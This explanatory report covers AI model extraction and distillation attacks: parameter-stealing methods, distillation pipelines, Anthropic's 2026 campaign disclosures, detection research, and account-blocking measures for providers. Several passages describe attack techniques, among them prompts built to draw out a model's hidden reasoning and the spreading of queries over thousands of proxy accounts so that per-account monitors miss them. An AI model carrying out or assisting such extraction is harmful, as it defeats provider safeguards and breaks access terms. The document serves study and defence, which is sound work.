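# Containing AI model extraction: blocking access and assessing what was copied

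## What model extraction is and what can still be contained

Model extraction means copying an AI model by sending it queries and using the answers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. Each reply carries some information about the model, and someone who collects enough replies can reconstruct part of the model or train another one to behave like it.

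How much the copier gets depends on the kind of model and how detailed its replies are. A model is made up of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets during training. Exact recovery means working out all of them. Partial recovery yields only some, such as a single layer, or a basic fact about the design. A functional copy is a separate model that the copier trains to give similar answers, and it contains none of the original numbers. Copiers usually make one by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own models. When the teacher's owner forbids it, the practice is called unauthorised distillation, though companies that accuse others of it prefer "distillation attack" or "illicit distillation".

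An intruder or a disloyal employee can steal a model's weights by copying the file that stores them, without querying the model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, put the size of that file at several terabytes for a leading model. Toner warned that a thief gains the model's capabilities outright and can modify it at will, whereas distillation cannot take a model wholesale. A company that loses its weights has to investigate a break-in, and blocking API accounts would not help.

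### Recovering the parameters

Exact recovery is easiest to see on a very small model. A logistic regression takes a few input numbers and returns a probability, for example the probability that a payment is fraudulent. With two inputs it first computes a score, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where w₁ and w₂ are weights and b is a constant, the bias. It then turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Anyone who sees the probability can undo that last step, because the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals z. Three well-chosen queries then give three simple equations:

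| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | b = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.953 | 3 | w₁ + b = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | w₂ + b = 0 |

The bias is 1 and the weights are 2 and −1. (The log-odds are rounded; the three decimals shown give 3.01 for the second.) The copier now has the whole model and can predict, without another query, that the input (1, 1) would return 0.881.

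The method comes from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which described model extraction as an attack on commercial prediction services and showed that it worked. For a logistic regression with d inputs, d + 1 random queries are very likely to be enough to copy it. The researchers tested their attacks on Amazon's and BigML's services, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. One logistic regression on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They also tested the obvious defence of returning only the predicted category, without its probability. Their slower attacks still matched the target on more than 99% of possible inputs for several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

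Nobody has done the same to a whole commercial language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) comes nearest, with a partial result. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before choosing each token, it computes an internal list of h numbers, and its last layer multiplies that list by a fixed matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the scores cannot vary independently. In the largest of the openly available LLaMA models tested, for example, 8,192 internal numbers became 32,000 scores. After somewhat more than h queries, every new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones, and the point at which this starts reveals h. The same algebra recovers the matrix, up to a transformation that the outputs do not determine.

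Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only the value of h, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. OpenAI had approved the experiment. Both it and Google later changed their APIs to make the attack harder, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. The layer is also a small part of the model, holding about 262 million of the 65 billion numbers in the LLaMA example, or 0.4%.

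The rest is much harder to extract, for reasons that Carlini and colleagues list. Earlier exact methods changed an input by a tiny amount and measured how the output changed, but a language model's input is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. Those methods also relied on one simple type of artificial neuron that production models do not use, and they could not handle attention and other standard components. Production models are orders of magnitude larger than any model previously extracted exactly. Their APIs also return numbers of limited precision, which introduces errors into the equations used for extraction.

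Another, simpler reason is that a rival has little need for the parameters. Research on extraction distinguishes fidelity, where the copy matches the original on every input, from accuracy, where it performs as well on some class of tasks. A laboratory that wants a model good at programming needs accuracy in programming. It does not need its model to make the same mistakes as the original, and training on the original's answers will get it some of the way with far less effort than recovering the parameters. Any copying of large models today therefore reproduces their behaviour rather than their parameters.

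### How distillation works

A copier chooses which skills to transfer by deciding what prompts to send and how often, as *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. That report comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that favours strong action against the practice. A lack of good prompts can limit copying. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) treats the number of distinct prompts a copier has as a separate limit from the number of queries it can afford, because writing a new, useful problem is harder than repeating a query. A copier can also ask the model it is copying to write the problems.

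Next, the copier sends the prompts and stores the responses. An exchange is one prompt and its response, and companies measure copying efforts by the number of exchanges. A campaign is a coordinated set of prompts sent as part of one copying effort.

The copier then filters out duplicates, junk and wrong answers. Wrong answers are easy to find when they can be checked against a known solution or with a software test. Developers also use models for this filtering, and a copier may use the teacher model. Otherwise the filtering happens on the copier's own machines, where the teacher's owner can't see it.

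The fourth step, supervised fine-tuning, trains the student, which is normally a language model already trained on large amounts of text. The student receives a prompt x and predicts the teacher's answer y one token at a time, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make each of the teacher's tokens more probable. Training minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where p is the probability that the student gives to the next token. The original form of distillation, from 2015, used the teacher's probabilities for all possible outputs, which carry more information than the chosen output alone. With language models, usually only the text is available, but it works well enough.

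The teacher can also serve as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes little ability, but judging whether someone has translated a large program into another language with every feature intact takes a very capable model. CNAS argues that a copier gains most from borrowing a stronger model for tasks that are this hard to grade. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that a competitor sent grading tasks to Anthropic's model Claude, using it as the scorer for another model's training. A student trained this way never needs to see an answer the teacher wrote, so a defence that works by degrading the teacher's text has very little to degrade when the teacher returns only a score.

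Copiers particularly want reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that many models write before an answer. Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a shop has in three boxes of twelve plus five loose ones. A student trained only on the answer, 41, could learn to produce that number without learning to multiply. The trace (3 × 12 = 36, then 36 + 5 = 41) gives it short steps, each easier to predict from the one before and usable in other problems. Libon and colleagues similarly say that the student learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. A copier can also use the trace to discard correct answers reached by bad reasoning.

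Developers know this and usually hide the full trace. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes copiers trying to obtain the trace indirectly by asking the model to explain its reasoning, to criticise and improve someone else's reasoning, or to explain in detail how it graded a piece of work.

None of this gives the copier a finished model. The copier still needs a base model, chips and engineers, but distillation lets it shorten or skip some phases of development. How much it gains is disputed. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers stay close behind American ones, and that there is too little public evidence to say how much it contributes. What matters to the teacher's owner is the leaked capability, meaning what the copier's model can do only because of the extracted answers. This may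 be much less than everything the copier's model can do.

### What containment means when the data has already left

Model extraction only partly fits cybersecurity's standard vocabulary for incident response. The current American guidance is revision 3 of Special Publication 800-61, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in April 2025 to replace a guide from 2012. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), as the revision is titled, uses a legal definition of "incident" that includes violations of acceptable use policies as well as damage to systems. Under this definition, a copying campaign plausibly counts as an incident even though nobody broke in.

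The 2012 guide arranged incident response as a cycle: preparation, then detection and analysis, then containment, eradication and recovery, then a review that fed into the next round of preparation. Revision 3 divides the same work among six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Responders pass on lessons as they learn them. Revision 3 still uses the older terms within these functions.

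Nelson and colleagues use "containment" to mean preventing an incident from expanding. This applies directly to model extraction, since the owner can try to stop further answers from reaching the copier. Eradication means removing what the attacker left behind and closing the way in, for example by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing vulnerabilities. This applies poorly to extraction because, although the owner can disable accounts, the way in is the product itself and the copied answers are stored on someone else's computers. Recovery means restoring systems to normal, often from clean backups. The owner of a copied model has nothing to restore, because the model's weights are intact and its service never stopped.

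Containment is difficult because the answers left through the service's normal interface, in reply to requests that the owner's systems accepted. The answers may also no longer belong to the owner. For example, OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 assigns to the customer whatever rights OpenAI has in the output, and OpenAI keeps control only by forbidding certain uses. The owner has no technical way to recall text that a customer has saved, and closing the account does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Containment must therefore be defined more broadly here than in NIST's guidance, as stopping or slowing further copying and limiting the harm from what has already been copied.

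That leaves the owner with three questions: how to stop more answers from getting out, what the copy can now do, and what rights the copying has affected. They require different people and take different amounts of time. Engineers can close an account in minutes, while the copier may not release its model for months, and the legal position may take years to settle. The second question corresponds to what incident responders call estimating the magnitude, which Nelson and colleagues rate among the hardest parts of any response. They warn that responders who examine only the known targets will underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere. A model owner would make the equivalent mistake by counting only the exchanges from accounts it has already caught.

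### Permitted and forbidden distillation

Before any of this, the owner has to know that the distillation was forbidden, which cannot be determined from the technique alone. Three cases show the difference between permitted and forbidden distillation.

A laboratory is allowed to distil its own models because it owns both the teacher and the student. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models.

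Suppose a shop asks a large model to sort 50,000 customer messages into complaints, returns and questions, then trains a small classifier on the results so that it can stop paying for the large model. This is distillation from another company's model without individual permission, but OpenAI's *Business terms* allow it. Customers may not use outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products, but they may develop models that categorise or organise data, provided they do not distribute them or offer them commercially to third parties. If the shop began to sell its classifier, it would lose that exception, and whether the use was allowed would depend on whether the classifier competes with OpenAI's products. Other providers may set different limits. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my outputs to train an AI model?* justifies the company's restrictions on the grounds that safety controls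 are lost, that Anthropic cannot see how the new model is used, and that it is unfair to build competitors on Anthropic's investment. Hardly any of these concerns apply to a classifier that sorts a shop's messages into three categories.

The owner's terms are a better guide than the published definitions. The Frontier Model Forum confines authorised distillation to work inside one company or under a permissive open-source licence, which excludes the shop even though OpenAI allows what it does. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as benefiting a foreign adversary or an entity under its jurisdiction. That definition would not cover an American start-up that copied an American model through false accounts.

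A competitor that trains a rival model through false accounts violates those terms in both its purpose and its means of access. OpenAI, for instance, requires accurate account information and bars customers from reselling access or trading API keys. Either breach is enough on its own, so a competitor that signed up under its real name would still break the terms, as would a student experimenting through a borrowed account. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of training rival models through false accounts. Its attribution rests on its own investigation and, for some of the accounts, on corroboration from unnamed industry partners. Whether breaking the terms also amounts to theft is a separate question, and the legal research group LawAI objects that many discussions assume it does.

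The owner can rarely tell from a single request whether it comes from the shop or the competitor, because both may ask for labels and the reasoning behind them. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every extraction method it describes also has benign uses, and Toner expects many attempts to restrict copying to affect legitimate customers too. To tell the two apart, the owner needs to know who is asking and what else they have asked for.

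## Confirming a campaign and finding its accounts

A single request reveals little about whether it belongs to an extraction campaign. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt from the campaigns it says it caught. The prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data, with its full reasoning. Many ordinary analysts could have written it. According to Anthropic, the campaign was detectable only because variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all seeking the same narrow skill.

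Investigators compare accounts, looking for heavy use concentrated on a few subjects. Someone copying a model mostly targets the skills they want, while most people's requests cover a wider range. Investigators also look for prompts that keep the same structure while the details change, which suggests that a script wrote them. Many honest customers show both patterns; for example, a company that processes invoices may send the same template all day.

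Payment details and timing connect accounts more directly. Two accounts that pay with the same card probably share an owner or a reseller. Twenty colleagues may well share a company card, though, so a shared card is more suspicious when the accounts present themselves as unrelated. Accounts whose traffic starts and stops together may be running from one program. A new account that runs at its usage limit from the first day is also worth checking, because most customers try a service before they depend on it, while a copier who expects to lose the account has reason to use it up quickly. However, a business moving a finished product over from another provider would start just as fast.

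### The February 2026 disclosure

Anthropic made its first public disclosure of copying campaigns on 23 February 2026. It said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the developers had gone through proxy networks, which are services that resell access through many accounts and hide who is asking. (One of them, it said, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.)

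| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Anthropic's stated basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
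| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product roadmap |

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, but Anthropic described its accounts most fully. The accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, or spreading requests over the accounts to get more of them through and attract less notice. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it, which would yield reasoning traces in bulk. Others asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted for teaching its own models to avoid such subjects. These requests narrow the possible sources to customers who have to comply with Chinese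 censorship, but there are many such customers.

Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and several access routes, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Moonshot later concentrated on reconstructing Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the traffic with the launch that followed. Anthropic also saw nearly half of MiniMax's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, although keen legitimate customers switch quickly too.

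Anthropic claims high confidence in all three attributions, but the evidence behind them varies in strength. Request metadata, such as where a request came from and what software sent it, is specific evidence if it really leads to named researchers. A match with a product roadmap is weaker evidence, because rival developers pursue the same skills on similar schedules. Outsiders can't check either claim because Anthropic published no logs, network addresses or account identifiers with the disclosure.

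OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month, telling a House committee that DeepSeek was using new, obfuscated methods and third-party routes to hide where its traffic came from, TechInformed reported. In April 2026 the White House also accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. The Chinese embassy in Washington called that accusation "pure slander", according to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026). As Uren reports them, the two governments' statements add no evidence about who ran the 24,000 accounts.

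In February 2026, Google's threat-intelligence group reported a much smaller campaign, which Uren puts at 100,000 queries to Gemini. The smallest of Anthropic's three campaigns was 50% larger. How hard a campaign is to find depends on how its queries are spread across accounts as well as on the total. A hundred thousand prompts from one new account would stand out at once, but they would be harder to notice if a thousand accounts sent a hundred each. Anthropic's figures average roughly 700 exchanges per account over an unstated period, and a busy legitimate application can send that many in an hour.

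### From one account's queries to a group's

Researchers first tried to catch copying one account at a time. PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller, Marchal and Asokan published in 2019, tracked the distribution of each client's successive queries and raised an alarm when it departed from benign use. A monitor like this needs many queries from the same account. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, approximates the strength of the evidence after v queries as z ≈ ε√v, where ε is the average signal per query and z is the number of standard deviations from normal. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the alarm sounds at z = 3. An account that sends all the queries itself triggers the alarm after 900. If 10,000 accounts share a million queries, each sends 100 and typically reaches z = 1, which is unremarkable.

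One approach is to analyze queries as a group. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) converted each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then tested whether the queries arriving in a period collectively differed from past benign traffic. On fourteen pairings of attack queries with normal ones, the test wrongly flagged 0.3% of benign samples and caught every sample containing only attack queries. Its detection rate averaged 90.5% across different proportions of attack queries.

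The test did much worse on real traffic. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran it on weekly logs of real chatbot conversations, with a threshold meant to give false alarms 1% of the time. The actual false alarm rate was 11.6%, and the test caught a simulated campaign of mathematics questions in only 60% of weeks. This is partly because users' interests change over time, so a threshold that suited traffic in spring may be wrong by autumn.

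Khilar's method looks for groups of accounts that change topics together, and compares each week's most distinctive group with those of past weeks. Khilar developed it on about a million messages from 98,331 internet addresses, treating each address as an account, and tested it on 17 later weeks not used to design it. Each week included 50 simulated campaign accounts, each sending no more messages than a typical user. When the campaigns drew on public training datasets, the method caught them in 86–100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Tests that examined accounts individually caught at most 1%, though these were run on the earlier weeks.

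Those results came from an unusually favourable setting. Hostile accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts examined, whereas 50 hostile accounts among a provider's 100,000 customers would be 0.05%. At a share of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught many of the hostile accounts while keeping false alarms low. The alarms also identified only some of the accounts in each campaign. In the earlier weeks, 94–100% of the accounts flagged by one version of the method were taking part, but it found only 12–31% of all participating accounts.

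Khilar traces most of these limits to honest coordination. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send one template from several accounts. A provider can notice a campaign only if it stands out more than any honest group active in the same week. If honest groups sometimes behave exactly like a campaign, no test of the queries can tell them apart. Suppose such a group appears in one week out of five, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks. It can catch the campaign in at most 0.01 ÷ 0.2, or 5%, of weeks, whatever test it uses.

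### Finding the software behind the accounts

The timing of queries provides evidence that does not depend on their content. Social networks have used timing to detect fraud for over a decade. CopyCatch, a method from 2013, searched for groups of accounts that acted at the same times (lockstep behaviour), as fake fans do when paid to "like" a page.

Accounts in a copying campaign may instead take turns. Khilar's fingerprinting paper starts from the fact that in most query scripts, a worker program sends a request and waits for the whole answer before sending the next. When there are more accounts than workers, software that Khilar calls the dispatcher has to choose an account for each request. It may go down a list in order, pick at random, or stay with one account for a while before moving on. Many of these methods leave a pattern in when requests arrive and answers finish.

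If four workers share 20 accounts, no more than four accounts can be busy at once, and whenever one falls idle another soon starts, so the total number of busy accounts stays unusually steady. Khilar measures this by dividing the variance of the total by the sum of the individual accounts' variances. The ratio is about 1 for unrelated users, whose activity is independent. For workers that are busy a fraction p of the time and choose among M accounts at random, it is (1 − p)/(1 − p/M). If the four workers are busy 75% of the time, that comes to 0.25/0.9625, or about 0.26. Other calculations can detect other ways of assigning work to accounts. For example, software that cycles through a list of accounts in order makes neighbouring accounts on the list busy at overlapping times, and the provider can work out the order of the list from its logs.

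The method works best when the provider already knows some of the accounts, perhaps from a content alarm or a shared card. Khilar ranked all the other accounts by how well their timing fitted the known ones. In a live test with 742 accounts, knowing 20% of a group gave a ranking score of 0.92–1.00 within 20 minutes for four ways of spreading traffic across accounts. Other ways scored 0.64–0.81. The score is the chance that a random member of the group ranks above a random outsider, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even a high score leaves mistakes near the top of the list. In an earlier run, one campaign scored 0.97, but an investigator who took as many top-ranked accounts as the campaign contained would have been right about 72% of them.

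For a harder test, Khilar used three separate hours of logs from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models, totaling about 2.2 million requests. The logs contained no known campaign, so Khilar added eleven simulated groups to each hour. The program correctly identified ten of the eleven every time and left at least 96% of randomly chosen groups of real accounts unflagged. The ranking from a known 20% scored 0.94–1.00 for the same four kinds as before. Searching for one of the simulated groups without any known accounts failed in all three hours.

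The search did find some real groups. In one hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. Random assignment would practically never produce counts that even, so a single program was almost certainly distributing the requests among them. Khilar could not tell whether the accounts were doing anything wrong.

Khilar proposes an experiment for accounts already under suspicion. The provider delays the end of some answers on one account by a fraction of a second, choosing which ones by secret coin flips. If requests on a second account start late after the delayed answers and on time after the others, the same worker is probably using both accounts. Because the provider made the coin flips, it can calculate exactly how often chance alone would produce a result that strong. A client can easily defeat the experiment by varying its own timing, and no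 timing test can distinguish some ways of dividing work among accounts from honest batch jobs.

Both of Khilar's papers are recent preprints by one independent researcher, and every campaign in them is simulated. But Khilar recorded predictions before the experiments and published the ones that failed, including 16 of 68 in the timing study. The published code lets others repeat the work, which nobody can do with Anthropic's detectors.

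### Why a flagged account may well be innocent

In October 2026 Anthropic described a two-stage classifier for blocking attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and reported a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. It also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The rate is the company's own figure, and neither article explains whether it counts requests or accounts. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show how many legitimate users were wrongly identified as part of a copying effort, because that also depends on how many legitimate users there are.

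In this example with invented numbers, a provider has 10 million accounts, 5,000 of them hostile. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 5,000 | 4,950 |
| Legitimate | 9,995,000 | 9,995 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 14,945 |

Only 4,950 of the 14,945 flagged accounts (33%) are hostile. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would remove about two legitimate customers for each hostile account.

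A second signal can greatly increase the share of hostile accounts among those the provider acts on, provided it is independent of the first. Suppose a payment check links 90% of hostile accounts to others in the campaign, and wrongly links 1% of legitimate accounts. The provider applies it to the 14,945 accounts already flagged and acts only on those the check also links to the campaign. That leaves 4,455 hostile accounts and about 100 legitimate ones, so nearly 98% of the accounts it acts on are hostile. However, the payment check misses 495 hostile accounts that the detector had caught.

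The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before any test, the odds that an account is hostile are 5,000 to 9,995,000, or about 1 to 2,000. A hostile account is 990 times as likely as a legitimate one to trigger the detector (99% ÷ 0.1%), so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 2. A hostile account is also 90 times as likely to fail the payment check (90% ÷ 1%), so failing that too raises the odds to about 45 to 1.

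Multiplying the two factors is valid only if the tests' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose half of the legitimate accounts on the list also fail the second check because whatever triggered the detector triggers the check too. About 5,000 legitimate accounts then remain beside the 4,455 hostile ones, and the hostile share is 47%. This could easily happen when the two tests look at content and timing. A company that runs large automated jobs through several accounts sends repetitive prompts and also uses a dispatcher, so both tests may flag it for the same innocent reason. Checking payment records or asking the customer to explain the traffic is more likely to catch such a mistake.

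Timing used alone also has a base-rate problem. Each of the three Chutes hours contained a group of real accounts that appeared to share a dispatcher. If there are ten honest groups with a shared dispatcher for every copying campaign, 10 of every 11 timing alarms will flag honest users. Khilar therefore recommends starting from an alarm for copying, then using timing to find the campaign's other accounts.

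### Acting together, copying, and working for someone

An accusation like Anthropic's claims that certain accounts act together, that they are copying the model, and that they work for a named organisation. Each claim needs its own evidence. Shared cards and matching timing can show that the same people control the accounts, but not why they use them. To show copying, the provider needs evidence of what the operators wanted, such as repeated attempts to obtain reasoning traces, or tasks that only make sense for training a model. Tests on a rival's finished model may later add to this evidence. To name an organisation, the provider needs evidence of identity, such as metadata that leads to the organisation's staff or infrastructure. Anthropic lists investigating an activity and attributing it as separate steps on its *Threat Intelligence* page, and commits to attribution only where the evidence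 allows.

A firm that publishes benchmark scores can send thousands of difficult questions from ten accounts, using one script, and save every answer. Its accounts clearly act together, and their content looks just like a copier's. When Khilar simulated honest groups working through a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, they set off the alarm in 79–80% of weeks, as often as copying campaigns did. The firm and the copier differ in what they do with the answers, which the provider cannot observe. However, a benchmarking firm tends to repeat a fixed set of questions whenever a new model appears, while a copier needs a steady supply of new ones. The firm also puts the same questions to rival models. In the Chutes logs, 16 accounts had each sent exactly 273 requests, every account to a different model and all at the same moments, and Khilar concluded that this was probably a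 benchmark in progress. A benchmarking firm can also usually point to published scores, so a short exchange of emails may be enough to identify it.

The provider knows a large business customer's name from the start. If an insurer spreads one queue of claims over ten accounts so that no single account reaches its limit, its timing will look like a campaign's. Khilar included a company like this in the experiments, and the program classified it the same way as a copying campaign. Given a few of the company's accounts, the ranking also found the rest more reliably than it did for any of the campaigns. Common billing explains the coordination but doesn't show whether the insurer is copying, since a competitor can open accounts under its own name too. The provider has to compare what the insurer asks for with what the contract allows.

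A reseller with mixed traffic is the hardest case, because evidence about the accounts may provide very little information about the people using them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), some of the accounts that Alibaba used for a large copying campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In another case, one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Even if a provider correctly linked every account in such a network and traced some of the requests to one laboratory, it would be wrong to attribute the whole network to that laboratory. The provider has to attribute the requests separately, using whatever metadata remains after the reseller has handled them.

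The requests may also be ordinary. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 accounts, and used at least some of the saved exchanges for training. That is about 56 requests per account. A provider could not detect copying from those prompts alone, because Moonshot only had to save the replies. But Anthropic says that Moonshot also sent follow-up requests to recover Claude's hidden reasoning from what it had saved, and a provider might recognise those. Anthropic also says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. In that case, the laboratory training the model need not have sent any queries, and the provider's logs would record only the users whose conversations someone sold. The provider can still act against a reseller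 that breaks its resale rules, even if it doesn't know which of the reseller's customers is training a model.

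## Blocking accounts, addresses and access routes

Once a provider decides that certain accounts belong to a copying campaign, it can block anything from a single request to a whole country. The table lists ten measures, roughly from narrowest to widest. The last column assumes that the provider already knows it made a mistake, which may take much longer to discover than to correct.

| Measure | What it stops | Who may suffer wrongly | How quickly the provider can undo it |
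|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | One answer | A user whose honest question resembles an extraction attempt | At once, though the user has to ask again |
| Lower a rate limit | High volume from one account | Businesses with large jobs | Minutes |
| Demand identity verification | Accounts with no genuine person or company behind them | People who lack the right documents or won't hand them over | Minutes to days |
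| Suspend an account | All use of that account | Its users, and the customers of any product built on it | Minutes, if the data is still there |
| Revoke a stolen key | All use of that key | The owner, whose own software stops too | Minutes for a new key, longer for the owner to install it |
| Ban every account tied to one organisation | Use of all the accounts the provider has linked | Accounts linked by mistake, and a reseller's ordinary customers | Days or weeks, because someone has to review each link |
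| Block an IP address or range | Traffic from those connections | Everyone else who shares them | Minutes, but the people affected may never complain |
| Refuse a payment method | New spending through a card or type of card | Honest customers who pay the same way | Minutes |
| Close a region | Direct access from that region | Everyone there | Minutes in software, much longer as a policy |
| Cut off a reseller or cloud route | All traffic through it | Its honest customers | Weeks, if the two sides need a new contract |

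### Refusals, limits and identity checks

Wrongly refusing a request does the least harm, because an honest user loses one answer and can rephrase the question. A classifier stops the request before an answer goes out. But the errors may not be spread evenly across customers. If a company's invoice template resembles an extraction attempt, the classifier will probably refuse every invoice. A false-positive rate of 0.1% could therefore stop one customer's product completely while leaving nearly all others unaffected.

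A provider that only refuses requests lets the copier keep testing and learn which techniques work. Anthropic says that one laboratory sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for drawing out its reasoning. Anthropic's safeguards rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the techniques that had worked.

Anthropic has since made that practice more expensive. It imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September 2026 it has charged for some blocked requests, in areas where it estimates the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that innocent customers may find it hard to accept being charged for an answer they didn't receive. Anthropic's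 *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99%. That figure covers several defences together, so it doesn't show how much blocking alone achieved. It is also Anthropic's own measurement on its own platform, not an independent audit, as KultureGeek notes.

A lower rate limit helps only if the campaign's accounts send many requests each. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A limit of 200 per account per day would have cut that traffic by about three-quarters until the copier found more accounts. Moonshot allegedly forwarded fewer than six customer requests per account per day to Claude, so any limit low enough to reduce that traffic would have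 been too low for ordinary customers.

Providers can also start new accounts on a low limit and raise it as payments clear. This slows a copier who tries to use up each account before losing it, though it would also hold back a start-up whose product became popular in its first week. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommend comparing an account's usage with its subscription (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). They allege that copiers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

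Unlike a refusal or a limit, an identity check gives honest customers a way to clear themselves. Anthropic says it can require one when its systems detect signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail. In February, Anthropic had already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Many genuine applicants in those groups, such as a two-person company founded last month, have little paperwork to show.

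An identity check takes an honest user a few minutes, while a network with 20,000 accounts needs 20,000 convincing identities. But passing it proves little about what the account is for. Someone with a genuine passport may be opening an account for a reseller, and a company's documents may not reveal who controls it. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company that had no obvious link to MiniMax and did not disclose the relationship.

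### Suspensions, stolen keys and bans on an organisation

A suspension stops all use of an account but leaves its data and settings in place, so it is a good temporary measure while someone checks the evidence. A suspension only inconveniences someone who uses a chatbot at home, but a company that built its product on the API may have to tell its customers that the product has stopped working.

Stolen API keys need different treatment, because banning the account would punish the victim of the theft. An API key is a secret string that software sends with each request so that the provider knows which account to charge. According to Anthropic, proxy networks often use keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. Revoking the key instead stops the thief, but it also stops any of the owner's programs that use the same key, and the owner may need days to find them all.

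Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find proxy accounts, works to attribute the activity to a specific organisation, and then acts against everything it has tied to that organisation, rather than banning accounts one at a time. When it is confident that requests belong to a copying campaign or other unauthorised use, it blocks them and bans the accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page also puts bans after attribution. The practice seems looser than the policy. In a separate case, where a studio in China ran fake dating profiles on Claude, Anthropic says that its general enforcement against account abuse often disrupts accounts from Chinese proxy networks, and that enforcement does not require knowing who the customer is.

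Identifying the organisation behind a campaign lets the provider ban more accounts. For example, Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. Once it has traced a campaign to a Chinese laboratory, it can therefore also close the accounts of that laboratory's foreign offices, whether or not they took part. A wrong attribution does more damage, because the provider may close more accounts belonging to an organisation that was not responsible.

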